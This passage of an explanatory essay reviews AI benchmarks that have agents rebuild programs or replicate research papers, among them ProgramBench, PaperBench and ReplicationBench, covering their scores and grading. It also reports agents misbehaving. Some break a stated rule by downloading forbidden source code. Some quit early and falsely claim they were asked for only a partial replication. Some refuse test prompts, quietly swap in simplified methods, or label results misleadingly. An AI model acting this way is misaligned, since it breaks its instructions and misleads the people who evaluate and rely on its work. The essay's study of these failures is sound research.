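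The agent that wrote the tests could see the source code, but the agents that do the task can't, so some tests may check behaviour that few people would think to try without having read the code.

### Finding one exit code

One of the programs is the file compressor zstd, whose `--test` option checks whether a compressed file is intact. Like other command-line programs, zstd returns a number called an exit code when it finishes, and 0 means success. A backup script might delete the original file only if `zstd --test` returns 0 for the compressed copy.

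The paper prints one of the tests for this option. The test compresses 4,096 random bytes, runs `--test` and expects 0. It then overwrites one byte in the middle of the compressed file, runs `--test` again and expects a nonzero number.

Suppose the documentation explains what `--test` is for but not what it returns for a damaged file. An agent can find out by compressing a file, changing a byte, running `--test` and printing the exit code. But it also has to choose a file that shows how zstd detects damage. Random data works well because it doesn't compress, so zstd stores it almost unchanged, and a program could unpack the damaged copy without an error. The real zstd reports an error because it compares the data with a checksum, a short number it calculated from the original data. An agent that tried only a file with its end cut off would also see an error, and might conclude that its own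 program only needed to check the file's structure.

An agent's program could fail this test because the agent overlooked `--test` in the documentation, never tried the option on a suitable damaged file, or saw the right behaviour but failed to reproduce it. The record of the agent's commands would usually show whether it had tried a damaged file.

The test as printed also has a small flaw. It sets the byte to 255 to damage the file, but about one random byte in 256 already has that value. The file is then unchanged, so even the real zstd fails the test. A few trial runs of the original program would usually miss this. If other tests have similar flaws, a perfect program could occasionally fail a task under all-or-nothing scoring.

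### The first nine models

Yang and colleagues tested nine models in mini-SWE-agent, a harness designed to give the model little more than a command line. Each run was limited to six hours and 1,000 steps. No model solved any task. Claude Opus 4.7 came closest, passing at least 95% of the tests on 3% of tasks. Its average pass rate was 51%, ranging from 74% on the easiest group of programs to 25% on the hardest.

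Unfinished runs explain very little of this. The agent submitted its work voluntarily in 98.1% of the 1,800 runs, and nearly all the others reached the six-hour limit. The median pass rate was 32%, so agents usually submitted programs that still failed most of the tests.

Some agents hardly looked at the original program. GPT 5.4 issued a median of 17 commands per task. In the four models that Yang and colleagues analysed in detail, 23% to 34% of actions involved running or inspecting the original program, which for GPT 5.4 would be about four to six commands. One command can run a program several times, but six commands are unlikely to reveal everything that 770 tests check. GPT 5.4 also tended to write nearly all its code in one step, and in 39.5% of runs it never changed a file after creating it. Its average pass rate was 38%.

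However, more activity didn't guarantee a better result. Claude Sonnet 4.6 used a median of 868 commands per task and Opus 4.7 used 157, but Opus had a slightly higher pass rate. Across all runs, the number of calls to the model correlated only weakly with the pass rate (r = 0.27). These counts include writing and compiling code, so we can't tell from them whether more experiments with the original program would have helped. That would require matching each failed test with the inputs the agent had tried, which Yang and colleagues did not do.

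### Short programs in a few files

Yang and colleagues compared the agents' code with the originals in the 207 runs that passed at least 75% of their tests. The agents' programs had a median of 1,173 lines in three files, while the originals had 3,068 lines in 15 files. With the four models they examined most closely, agents wrote 10% to 29% as many functions as the human developers, and the functions were longer.

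The code is shorter partly because features are missing, since these programs could still fail a quarter of the tests. Agents also used Python in 36% of all runs, and Python usually needs fewer lines for the same job than Rust, Go, C or C++, the languages of nearly all the originals.

An agent that puts a whole program in one file hasn't missed a requirement in ProgramBench, though the program may be harder to maintain. The executable shows what the program does, not how to organise its code, so the agent's choice of file structure is gap-filling. In Microsoft's study, a single application file did break a requirement, because the task file asked for a reusable library.

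### When agents could look up the source code

Yang and colleagues also ran four models with internet access but still forbade them to look up the original source code. Nine language-model judges reviewed the record of each run. A majority of judges found cheating in 36% of tasks for Sonnet 4.6, 21% for Claude Opus 4.6, 20% for Gemini 3 Flash and 1% for GPT 5 mini. In most of the runs judged to involve cheating, the agent had obtained source code, for example by copying the project from GitHub or by installing it with a package manager and reading the downloaded files.

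These are probably the clearest cases of agents disregarding a stated rule on ProgramBench, because the rule was in their instructions and the forbidden action is in the record. The percentages are uncertain because the judges disagreed on 40% to 57% of tasks for the three models with high rates. In one run, Sonnet 4.6 read source code on its own machine for other libraries that the program used. Five judges called this cheating and four called it legitimate. Yang and colleagues blocked the internet in the main experiment, so online lookups can't explain the main results.

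Memorisation is harder to rule out, because all 200 programs are public. In another experiment, agents had to use a different programming language from the original program's, so they couldn't reproduce its code from memory. The two Opus models did noticeably worse, the three GPT models improved by about four points each, and the rest hardly changed. On the benchmark's website in May, Yang and colleagues gave the near-zero scores as their first reason for not worrying about memorisation, but that reason no longer holds.

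### From no solved tasks to 38

The first success came within a week of the paper, when GPT 5.5 solved one task at two reasoning settings, which control how much the model thinks before it acts. Lieret (2026), one of the benchmark's creators, pointed out that it used C in one run and Python in the other. On the official leaderboard of 11 May, GPT 5.5 at its highest reasoning setting had solved one task and passed at least 95% of the tests on 13.5% of tasks.

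The most recent detailed results come from Vals AI, a company that evaluates models independently. It used the same 200 tasks, harness and limits, but its runs are separate from the official ones. The table keeps the three measures apart:

| Date (2026) | Evaluator | Model | All tests passed | At least 95% passed | Average pass rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 May | Yang and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% of tasks | 3.0% of tasks | 51.2% |
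| 11 May | Yang and colleagues | GPT 5.5, highest setting | 0.5% | 13.5% | not listed |
| 19 November | Vals AI | Claude Fable 5.2 | 19.0% | 63.5% | 87.8% |
| 19 November | Vals AI | Claude Opus 5.5 | 18.5% | 65.0% | 87.0% |
| 19 November | Vals AI | GPT-6 Astra | 5.5% | 50.0% | 85.4% |
| 19 November | Vals AI | GPT-6.1 Sol | 3.0% | 46.0% | 85.3% |
| 19 November | Vals AI | Gemini 4 Argon | 2.5% | 41.0% | 83.7% |

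Fable 5.2 solved 38 tasks and Opus 5.5 solved 37, so they are effectively tied. Sonnet 4.6 solved no tasks in the original experiment and one in Vals AI's, which also suggests that a one-task difference means little. The improvement since May is far too large to be due to chance.

Much of it is also recent. Vals AI reports that Fable 5.1 fully solved 7% of tasks and Fable 5 fully solved 2%. The Fable 5 figure may not describe that model at all. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, a report from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Fable 5 refused some test prompts or passed them to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8, and its fallback rate on ProgramBench was 100%.

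### The last 5% of the tests

A program that passes 95% of a task's tests may still lack something its users need. On a task with 770 tests, the median, it can fail 38. On the task with the most tests, it can fail 732. Yang and colleagues also warn that every task includes very easy tests, such as checks that the program has a particular option or responds to a request for help.

Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra differ by only 2.4 points in average pass rate, but Fable solved 38 tasks and Astra solved 11. Each model also had 89 tasks on which it passed at least 95% of the tests but not all of them. So Fable solved 30% of the tasks on which it reached 95%, and Astra solved 11%. As in Zero2Repo, models with similar pass rates can differ greatly in how many tasks they solve.

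Fable also worked much longer, averaging just over two hours per task compared with Astra's 27 minutes, and used more than 20 times as many tokens. It may have spent some of that time comparing its program with the original on unusual inputs. But time alone isn't enough, since Muse Spark 1.3 Max averaged almost five and a half hours and solved 2.5% of tasks.

In Vals AI's totals, Fable averages 87.8% overall but falls short of 95% on 73 tasks. Its average pass rate on those tasks must therefore be about 67% to 73%, which means it is missing a substantial part of the tested behaviour, not just obscure details. Even 38 failures on a nearly complete program could all come from a single missing command.

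Neither leaderboard shows how many failed tests cover documented behaviour, so the share of failures caused by careless reading is unknown.

### Behaviour that no document mentions

Some behaviour may be nearly impossible to discover. *Is ProgramBench Impossible?*, a May 2026 essay, gives the example of seqtk, a program for processing biological sequences. The hidden tests use two of its commands that the supplied documentation doesn't mention. One finds stretches of a repeated letter, and the other, `kfreq`, counts short subsequences.

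An agent can't run a command without knowing its name, and it is unlikely to guess "kfreq". A model that remembered seqtk from its training data could supply the name, but its instructions require it to work from observation alone, even if it recognises the program. An agent could therefore fail this task because it followed its instructions.

Yang and colleagues had reviewed all 200 tasks and reported no tests of undocumented commands or options. They probably missed at least this one, because the example is specific and, according to the essay, the test-writing agent knew the commands were undocumented. Agents have now solved dozens of the benchmark's tasks, so it isn't impossible as a whole, but the highest achievable score may be somewhat below 100%.

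More commonly, tests require exact wording. The automatic checker would reject a check for the word "error" as too short, so a test of an error message probably requires a longer piece of the original text. A program that reports the same problem in different words would then fail. This is a missed requirement because the instructions call for identical behaviour, even if the documentation never quotes the message. An agent can easily find the wording if it thinks to trigger the error. Users may not care about the difference unless other software reads the message.

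Yang and colleagues also looked for tests that depend on incidental details of the original code, such as how it rounds the last digits of a calculation. They identified five programs where such tests were plausible, including a calculator and a molecular simulator, and found none in them. They argue that any consistent behaviour an agent can observe is fair to test, because nobody can reliably separate meaningful behaviour from accidents of the code. For example, the eighth decimal place may be irrelevant in one program but essential in another that calculates a satellite's path.

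The essay suggests weighting tests by importance, or checking whether other software that relies on the program still works with the new version. Either would make the score better reflect what a user would notice. But someone would have to decide which behaviour matters, a judgement Yang and colleagues wanted to avoid.

### MirrorCode: the same idea with example tests

*MirrorCode*, which the research institute Epoch AI developed with the evaluation group METR and launched in June 2026, has a similar design. Agents rebuild 25 programs without their source code, and each rebuilt program's output must match the original's exactly, including on hidden tests. The programs range from Unix utilities to interpreters and cryptography tools. The public leaderboard uses the 15 medium and large programs. Agents rebuild each one in two prescribed languages, usually Go and Ada, and Epoch AI runs each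 of the 30 resulting tasks three times.

The main difference is that MirrorCode also gives agents tests that demonstrate the intended behaviour. If one of these tests used `kfreq`, the agent would learn that the command exists. The benchmarks also select programs differently. Yang and colleagues note that, for an early version with four programs, the MirrorCode team chose ones that seemed feasible for a human engineer to rebuild under similar conditions, while ProgramBench accepts any behaviour that the original shows consistently.

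Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest score at MirrorCode's launch, 56%, according to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days on a single MirrorCode task*, though every model failed the most complex programs. The same model solved no ProgramBench tasks. The example tests and the choice of programs probably explain part of the difference, and the time allowed may also contribute. One MirrorCode run lasted 19 days and cost $2,600, while ProgramBench stops every run after six hours.

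## PaperBench: replicating machine-learning papers against a hidden rubric

Starace and colleagues at OpenAI released PaperBench in April 2025 to measure how much of a paper's work an agent can redo. It contains 20 machine-learning papers, and agents are scored against a rubric they never see. An agent replicating a paper usually has only the text, which may omit settings the agent needs, whereas an agent in ProgramBench can settle most doubts by running the original program.

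### From a paper to a script

All 20 papers were Oral or Spotlight papers at the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). Starace and colleagues left out pure theory, work that needs several machines or new human data, and papers with too little detail to replicate. They then approached 42 authors, and 20 agreed to help. The selected papers are therefore probably easier to replicate than most.

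For each paper, the agent receives the text and the addendum of author clarifications, which also lists any parts the agent can skip. If the paper omits a learning rate but the addendum supplies it, the learning rate is a stated requirement. If neither gives a learning rate, the agent has to choose one, which is gap-filling.

Some papers also have a second addendum that only the grader sees, with reference information to make grading more accurate. If this addendum specified a detail that the agent had no way to know, the grader might count the agent's own choice as a missed requirement. The PaperBench paper reports no such case.

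The agent may browse the internet but may not use the authors' code or anyone else's replication. It must deliver a repository with a script, `reproduce.sh`, that runs the experiments and regenerates the results. When the agent finishes, the evaluators copy the repository to a fresh machine with one graphics processor and run the script there. Only output from that run counts as a result, so an agent gains nothing by typing the paper's numbers into a results file beforehand.

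### Three kinds of requirement

The rubric for each paper is a tree that splits a broad requirement, such as "the paper has been reproduced", into narrower ones. The requirements at the ends of the branches are called leaves, and the grader marks each leaf as met or not met. The 20 papers have 8,316 leaves in total. Two research engineers drafted each rubric and one of the paper's authors checked it, which took several weeks per paper.

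The leaves are of three kinds. These examples all come from the rubric for one paper, which is about predicting what a language model will forget when someone updates it:

- **Code written** (3,674 leaves). The repository contains code that collects a particular model's answers on a test set, marks them by exact match and builds two datasets from the outcome.
- **Code run** (4,076 leaves). The script has evaluated one version of the prediction method on every combination of model, dataset and fine-tuning setup in one of the paper's tables, and has recorded the scores.
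- **Result matched** (566 leaves). The recorded scores show that removing one term from the method, the frequency prior, makes the predictions worse on average in every setup.

If an agent never writes the evaluation code, it also fails the leaves for running that code and for matching its results. The rubric lists such leaves in order but does not record which depend on which, so the number of failed leaves can be much larger than the number of separate mistakes.

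A result leaf can also fail when the agent has done nothing wrong, because machine-learning experiments involve chance and a faithful replication may not show the effect reported in the paper. Such a failure still counts as a missed requirement as defined here, but it is weak evidence of how the agent treated the specification.

### How fine a requirement can be

One of the 20 papers presents a method for training agents to pursue goals that they infer from examples of rewards. The method sorts each reward into one of 32 bins. A leaf in the rubric requires the code to rescale the reward to between 0 and 1, multiply it by 32 and round down.

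A rescaled reward of 0.40 becomes 12.8 and goes into bin 12. An agent that rounded to the nearest whole number would put it in bin 13, and one that used 64 bins would put it in bin 25. Both agents would have missed the requirement, but their programs would run without errors and might learn roughly as well as a correct one.

Even this leaf is ambiguous when the reward is exactly 1. The formula gives 32, which would be a 33rd bin because the numbering starts at 0. A careful programmer would probably put that reward in bin 31. If the paper and the addendum don't cover the case, that choice fills a gap in the specification, but a strict grader could mark it as a departure from the formula.

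This leaf is one of 437 for that paper, and it is five levels below the top of the tree.

### From leaves to a score

Every requirement in the tree has a weight that reflects its importance compared with its siblings. A branch's score is the weighted average of the scores directly below it, and this calculation continues up to the top. Here is a small invented example:

| Branch | Weight | Score | Weight × score |
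| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The paper's new method | 3 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| An older method for comparison | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| A robustness check | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 6 | | 3.5 |

The replication score is 3.5 divided by 6, or 58%.

Suppose the first branch has two equally weighted leaves and the agent met one of them, while the other branches have one leaf each. The agent met two of the four leaves (50%) but scored 58%, because the missed leaf in the first branch lowered the score by 25 points and the missed robustness check lowered it by 17. A replication score therefore measures how much of the work the agent did, weighted by importance, and readers cannot calculate the number of missed requirements from it.

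The benchmark's main score is the unweighted average of the scores on its 20 papers, so the paper with the longest rubric (1,963 leaves) counts as much as the paper with the shortest (69 leaves).

### Plenty of code, few results

In the main experiment, each agent had one graphics processor and up to 12 hours per paper. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, with an average score of 21.0%. OpenAI's o1 scored 13.2%, and the other four models scored 6% or less. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the scores are now mainly of historical interest.

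The scores for each kind of leaf are more informative. The table includes two harnesses, BasicAgent and IterativeAgent. IterativeAgent prevents the agent from ending its run early.

| Model and harness | Code written | Code run | Result matched | Overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, BasicAgent | 35.4% | 1.8% | 0.7% | 21.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, IterativeAgent | 27.5% | 1.1% | 0.9% | 16.1% |
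| o1, BasicAgent | 19.5% | 5.7% | 0.0% | 13.2% |
| o1, IterativeAgent | 43.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% | 24.4% |
| o1, IterativeAgent, 36 hours | 42.4% | 7.4% | 1.4% | 26.0% |
| Best of three human experts, three papers | 72.4% | 20.4% | 8.9% | 41.4% |

Nearly all of the models' credit came from code that looked right to the grader. Very little of that code ran successfully in the agents' scripts, and almost none of it produced the paper's results. The scripts ran for an average of 5.5 minutes, although the evaluators allowed 12 hours. Most of the papers' experiments probably need far longer than 5.5 minutes, so the scripts probably included few of them at full size.

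Part of the drop in scores from writing code to running it may come from repositories that lack `reproduce.sh`. Without that file, a repository scores zero on every leaf of the second and third kinds, however good its code is.

Scores also varied widely between runs on the same paper. With IterativeAgent, o3-mini scored 68%, 54% and 14% in three attempts at one paper.

### Agents that stopped early

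In early trials on a few papers, Starace and colleagues found that some agents described a plan but wrote no code, and some didn't try to read the whole paper. Reasoning models such as o1 tended to submit everything in a single response. The researchers revised the instructions to discourage these habits and renamed the "submit" tool "end task" so that agents wouldn't use it too soon.

In the main runs, every model except Claude 3.5 Sonnet still often stopped well before the time limit, saying that it had finished or had met a problem it couldn't solve. Agents that stopped early usually claimed that they had been asked for only a partial replication.

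These habits lead to missed requirements in different ways. An agent that hasn't read an appendix has overlooked the settings in it rather than replaced them. The claim about a partial replication is closer to improvisation, because the agent substituted a smaller task for the one it was given, though it may have believed the claim. Instructions to do as much as possible are easy to misread as permission to do less, and the paper doesn't say whether wording like that encouraged the claim.

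To keep agents from stopping early, the researchers built IterativeAgent, which has no tool for ending the task, so the agent has to work until time runs out. Each prompt asks only for the next step. With these changes, o1's score rose from 13.2% to 24.4% and o3-mini's from 2.6% to 8.5%, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from 21.0% to 16.1%. Because the prompts changed too, the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of early stopping. Starace and colleagues suspect that the new prompts suited OpenAI's models better, and that Claude might have gained from a version that only removed the tool for ending the task.

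o1's gain came entirely from its score on code leaves, which more than doubled. Its scores for running code and matching results didn't improve. o1 evidently could have written much of the code it left out in the main experiment, but stopped too soon. Its failure to run the papers' experiments had some other cause. Extending the time limit to 36 hours added less than two points, and most of o1's progress came in the first hour.

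### What experts managed in 48 hours

To measure how well people could do, Starace and colleagues recruited eight researchers who had a doctorate in machine learning or were studying for one. Each worked on papers they felt confident about replicating. They received the same materials as the agents and could use assistants such as ChatGPT. Three people attempted each paper, and after a week only the person with the best score continued.

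On the three papers that these experts worked on for a full 48 hours, they averaged 41.4%, compared with 26.6% for o1. The agent scored higher at first, probably because the experts spent the early hours reading, but they overtook it after about 24 hours.

By weight, even the experts missed 28% of the requirements for writing code, 80% of those for running it and 91% of those for matching results. These figures come from the best of three attempts, so a typical expert would have missed more. They probably needed more than the 48 hours they had, since even a strong researcher can take weeks to repeat a long series of experiments. A low score alone therefore doesn't show that an expert or an agent ignored the paper.

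PaperBench, unlike Zero2Repo, has no reference implementation, so it is also unclear whether anyone could score 100%. The authors' own repositories wouldn't, because many are incomplete or contain bugs, and none has the required script.

### A judge that is weakest on code

Grading one replication by hand takes an expert tens of hours, so PaperBench uses a language model, o3-mini, as its judge. The judge grades each leaf separately, based on the paper, the addenda, the requirement and the relevant files. If the repository is too long to read at once, the judge first ranks the files by relevance and then reads the top ones. Grading a paper this way costs about $66, compared with perhaps $1,200 for 12 hours of an expert's time.

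Starace and colleagues tested the judge on JudgeEval, a set of partial replications of five papers that people had graded leaf by leaf. They report F1 scores, which combine how often the judge is right when it marks a requirement as met with the share of met requirements it finds. A perfect judge would score 1.

| Judge | Overall | Code written | Code run | Result matched |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
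| Random guessing | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.46 |
| GPT-4o | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| o3-mini | 0.83 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.94 |

The judge scores a reassuring 0.83 overall, but it does worst on code, where the agents earned nearly all of their credit. Checking whether a table of results exists is easier than reading code to decide whether a loss function matches an equation in the paper.

Suppose an agent meets 40 of 100 code requirements, and both of the judge's rates are 72%. The judge marks 40 requirements as met, but the agent met only about 29 of those. The score of 40% is still correct, even though about 22 of the 100 verdicts are wrong. The 60 requirements marked as missed include about 11 that the agent met and leave out about 11 that it missed.

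A replication score may fairly summarize an agent's work even if the individual verdicts behind it are unreliable, because errors can cancel out in the total. A list of those verdicts would still contain the errors. But the errors may not balance, and a lenient judge would undercount misses throughout.

In an experiment with one submission, Starace and colleagues merged the detailed requirements into broader ones. Grading cost a tenth as much, and the overall score stayed close to the original. They found that the method worked badly in other cases, but this result illustrates that the overall score may depend little on verdicts on individual requirements.

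### Runs that used forbidden sources

A simple monitor searched the agents' records for the addresses of forbidden websites, and people reviewed the matches. They found forbidden sources in 10 of 646 runs and set those runs' scores to zero. According to the results for individual papers, six of these runs used Gemini 2.0 Flash, three used DeepSeek-R1 and one used GPT-4o.

The 1.5% rate is far below the 20% to 36% that judges found for three of the models in ProgramBench's experiment with internet access, but the methods differ too much to compare the figures directly. PaperBench's monitor would miss a copy of the code at an address that wasn't on the list, and weaker models may also have been worse at finding code online. The ten runs scored zero because the agent broke a rule, so their scores don't show how much of the paper it replicated.

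### Later scores, mostly for code alone

A full evaluation costs roughly $400 per paper for a 12-hour run of o1, plus grading. To lower the cost, Starace and colleagues also released PaperBench Code-Dev, in which the judge considers only the code leaves and nobody runs the script. o1 scored 43.4% on this version.

Code-Dev is a poor substitute for the full benchmark. Across o1's runs, the correlation between the two scores was 0.48, so one accounts for about a quarter of the variation in the other. Later reports often call both versions "PaperBench", so readers can easily mistake a score for writing code as a measure of how well an agent replicated results.

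These are some of the later Code-Dev scores:

| Date | Source | Model or agent | Code-Dev score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| April 2025 | Starace and colleagues | o1, IterativeAgent | 43.4% |
| August 2026 | *ReproAgent* | DeepCode | 73.5% |
| August 2026 | *ReproAgent* | ReproAgent with Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73.7% |
| August 2026 | Qwen | Qwen3.7-Max | 64.8% |
| August 2026 | Qwen | Claude Opus 4.8 | 80.3% |
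| August 2026 | Qwen | Claude Fable 5 | 88.8% |
| August 2026 | Qwen | GPT-5.6 Sol | 90.5% |
| August 2026 | Qwen | Qwen3.8-Max | 93.0% |

*ReproAgent* (2026) describes an agent that keeps a list linking each requirement in the paper being replicated to the code meant to satisfy it. Its average score is practically the same as that of DeepCode, another replication agent. *ReproAgent*'s comparison with simpler agents is misleading because it mixes scores from two versions of the benchmark. For one paper, it reports a gain of 51 points on Code-Dev, from 16.6% for Claude with BasicAgent to 67.8% for its own agent. But Starace and colleagues reported the 16.6% for the full benchmark, where the agent also has to run its code and match the results. The same error affects the other papers in the comparison that I could check against the original tables.

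Qwen, Alibaba's model developer, ran its tests with BasicAgent and a 12-hour limit, and used Claude Opus 4.6 as the judge, so its scores are not strictly comparable with those from 2025. Qwen also warns that a fallback model may have handled some of Fable 5's work. Still, the change since o1 is much too large to come from the judge alone, and current models write most of the code that the rubrics require.

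It is less clear how much of that code works. On the line that Starace and colleagues fitted to o1's runs, 93% on Code-Dev would correspond to about 47% on the full benchmark, but this estimate is unreliable because the line is based on one old model with much lower scores. In Qwen's own results, Qwen3.8-Max beat Opus 4.8 by 12.7 points on Code-Dev, where a judge reads the code, but trailed it by 13.5 points on NL2Repo-Bench, where hidden tests run the code. The tasks and harnesses differ, so this only hints that code can do better with a judge than it does when run.

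Memorization may also have raised the recent scores. Most of the papers have public code, and Starace and colleagues warned that future models might have learned it in training.

Later results that include running the code are harder to find. For its December 2025 system card for GPT-5.2, OpenAI tested agents on ten of the papers without internet access. GPT-5.2 Thinking scored one point below GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the company's best model on the benchmark at the time. The March 2026 card for GPT-5.4 Thinking no longer included PaperBench among its tests of AI self-improvement.

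### Which requirements agents miss

PaperBench marks a leaf as failed without classifying the failure. Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *SA-Bench*, criticise this and try to fill the gap. They ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 on five PaperBench papers, collected the 312 code leaves that it failed, and sorted the judge's explanations into four groups:

- **Numbers.** The code has the wrong value for a constant, a threshold or the size of a layer.
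- **Method.** A step or formula is missing, or something else has taken its place.
- **Protocol.** A dataset, a comparison method or a test environment is missing.
- **Order.** The steps run in the wrong sequence, or the agent has merged them.

The pilot is weak evidence of how agents read papers. Each run lasted at most 15 minutes, so many of the failures may be unfinished work. The judge was GPT-4o, which had an F1 score of only 0.68 on code leaves in JudgeEval, so some of the 312 failures were probably grading errors.

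Hu and colleagues then built a more substantial benchmark of 30 papers from 2025, which they broke down into 1,491 claims about what the code should do. A judge reads the code without running it and scores each claim on a five-point scale from 0 to 1. Code gets 0.25 if it replaces the core mechanism with a different approach and 0.5 if it lacks an important step. The best of 12 combinations of model and harness, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with PaperCoder, averaged 0.301.

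That is far below the Code-Dev scores, but the two don't necessarily conflict. The papers are newer, the models are weaker than the best in Qwen's table, and a single claim can include several details. One claim requires 350 rounds of training, a batch size of 768 and three other settings.

Agents did best on numbers, with an average of 0.290, and worst on protocol, with 0.160. Hu and colleagues explain that an agent can copy a number from the text, while a comparison method or a dataset involves many decisions that all have to be right. They write that the four groups came in the same order for every combination, but their table shows exceptions among the weaker models, such as GPT-4o in the simplest harness, which did worst on numbers.

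About 39% of all verdicts were zeros. Hu and colleagues sorted these by searching the judge's explanations for keywords:

| Reason for the zero | Share of zeros |
| --- | --- |
| Code with a matching name, but the wrong content | 40.8% |
| A stub or placeholder | 16.2% |
| A standard method or dataset that the paper names but doesn't define | 8.0% |
| Other or unclassified | 35.0% |

A stub, which is an empty function or a note to write the code later, shows that the agent had read the requirement but left the work undone. Code with the wrong content is harder to interpret, and the largest group of zero scores could include a lot of improvisation or almost none.

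Letting agents run their code hardly helped the stronger models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.272 in the simplest harness and 0.277 in OpenHands, which is designed around running code and fixing errors. Hu and colleagues point out that an error message can reveal a crash, but code that implements the wrong algorithm may run without errors.

### A judge that can run the code

Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026), in *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, give the judge more evidence. They remove one figure from a paper and give an agent an hour to recreate it. The judge, also a coding agent, has ten minutes to inspect the repository, the record of the first agent's work and the original figure, and it can rerun the first agent's code.

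When PaperBench's judge grades a result leaf, it has access to the script and its output but not the rest of the source code, so a program that printed the paper's numbers without running the experiment could pass. The judge used by Falck and colleagues could open the program and check where the numbers came from, and its rubric includes a separate score for honest conduct.

The agent is also instructed to run the most faithful smaller version it can if an experiment is too large for the hour. Reducing the experiment is therefore part of the task, not a departure from it, though the agent still has to decide what to cut. PaperBench's agents had no such explicit rule when they settled for a partial replication.

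A language model wrote these rubrics, although PaperBench found in 2025 that models couldn't write reliable ones unaided. To check the grading, Falck and colleagues collected 117 rankings from 20 researchers, and they report that the judge agrees with those rankings. But a judge that agrees with researchers about which replication is best could still be wrong about individual requirements, so the same doubt remains about using it to count missed requirements.

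*Coding-agents can replicate scientific machine learning papers* (2026) makes some of the checking part of the agent's work. The agent divides the paper into targets, such as a particular number in a table, and records evidence for each. It can mark a target as matched only after specified checks, because its final message alone is not enough evidence that it replicated anything.

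## Replication in astrophysics and social science, and the gaps that papers leave

Liu, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *The Last Human-Written Paper*, measured how often the PaperBench papers leave out details needed for replication. They checked the text of 23 papers (the main benchmark has 20) against 8,921 rubric requirements. The text gave all the detail needed for only 45.4% of the requirements, and for 37.3% of those about writing code. Missing hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate) made up about a quarter of the gaps. PaperBench's addenda fill some of these gaps, but papers don't normally come with an addendum.

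An agent replicating a paper has to make many choices of its own, and a grader who finds an unexpected choice has to search the paper before calling it a mistake. The relevant sentence may be in an appendix or in an earlier paper that the authors cite. A paper may also omit a step that specialists take for granted, and an agent that skips it will get the wrong result without violating anything in the text.

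### Checking a replication by its numbers

*ReplicationBench* (Ye, Yuan and colleagues, October 2025) tested agents on 20 peer-reviewed astrophysics papers. Much astrophysics research needs only archived data and a computer, so an agent can repeat the whole study. The benchmark splits the papers into 111 tasks, most written by an author of the relevant paper. The answer to each task is one or more numbers.

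One of the easiest tasks is to count the stars in a catalogue from the Gaia space telescope that meet four criteria, such as lying within 250 parsecs of the Sun in the plane of the Galaxy. The answer is 864,268. One of the hardest is to build a method for calculating the gravitational forces among many particles and report how far its results differ from those of a high-precision calculation. An expert would need a few minutes for the first and several weeks for the second.

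The agent receives the paper's text, the data and instructions for each task, and has up to six hours. Ye and colleagues removed the figures and masked any numbers that would give away the answers. An answer is correct if it falls within a tolerance set by the paper's author, and a task counts as solved only if all its numbers are correct.

Grading only the numerical results requires no judge or detailed rubric, but a wrong number doesn't show where the agent went wrong. The tolerances allow for random sampling and numerical effects, but not for different reasonable choices. Suppose that neither the paper nor the task mentions a small correction that astronomers sometimes apply to Gaia's distance measurements. An agent that applies it will count a slightly different number of stars and may fail the task, even though the correction was a reasonable choice. An agent can also pass with a method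 that contradicts the paper, if the result is close enough. The instructions tell agents that they will be graded on how faithfully they follow the paper's steps, but the benchmark score depends only on the numbers.

### Low scores from the models of 2025

The table shows averages over several attempts, using a simple harness:

| Model | Version | Score | Best attempt | Tasks completed | Median time |
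| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 22% | 39% | 88% | 40 min |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | 19% | 36% | 89% | 31 min |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 19% | 33% | 93% | 37 min |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 18% | 28% | 87% | 18 min |
| o3 | April 2025 | 16% | 31% | 76% | 5 min |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | May 2025 | 15% | 33% | 69% | 18 min |
| o4-mini | April 2025 | 14% | 22% | 61% | 2 min |

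If "completed" means that the agent submitted an answer, Sonnet 4.5 answered about two thirds of the tasks incorrectly and left only an eighth unanswered. Unanswered tasks were a bigger problem for o4-mini, which left 39% unanswered and typically stopped after two minutes.

Some correct answers may also have come from memory. When Ye and colleagues took away the tools for running code and made the models guess, o3 still got about 8% of the answers right, half its normal score. The normal instructions forbade this, and Ye and colleagues saw no evidence of guessing in the final runs.

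All these models are more than a year old, so their scores are a poor guide to current agents' performance. How the agents failed is more informative.

### Simplified methods

Together with paper authors and other experts, Ye and colleagues identified three main kinds of failure:

- **Lack of persistence.** The agent submits early, wrongly claiming that the task is impossible or needs too much computing power.
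- **Conceptual or procedural errors.** The agent misunderstands the method, leaves out a step or carries out a different procedure.
- **Technical failures.** The agent has a sound plan but can't execute it, for example because its program runs out of memory or can't read an old file format.

They don't say how common each kind was. Some procedural errors were gaps that agents filled badly, often by leaving out steps that only a specialist would know to include. Some agents also improvised despite having the complete procedure, and failed by "intentionally implementing a simplified or fallback version of the core methodology".

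The instructions allowed some fallbacks. If an agent couldn't install a software package after several attempts, it had to say so and use another method that still did real computation. If it couldn't compute a result at all, it had to leave the answer blank.

Two runs annotated by the papers' authors show how hard it can be to classify a departure. One paper studies gas flowing out of galaxies. Each bright line in a galaxy's spectrum is a sum of two bell curves, one narrow and one broad, and the paper is mainly about the gas that produces the broad one. Claude 3.7 Sonnet fitted both curves in the first task. The second task included an explicit note to reuse that fit, but the model wrote new code that fitted a single curve and recorded that there was no broad component. A later task combined values from the two incompatible fits.

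This is clearly a missed requirement, and the first task shows that the agent was able to meet it. The published excerpts don't show whether it chose the simpler fit on purpose or lost track of the note. The label it gave the result was also misleading, because a reader would think the agent had looked for a broad component and found none.

The other paper is about calibrating radio receivers. It chooses between simple and complex models by calculating the "evidence" for each, a measure that rewards a good fit and penalises unnecessary complexity. OpenAI's o3 replaced the paper's equation with this one:

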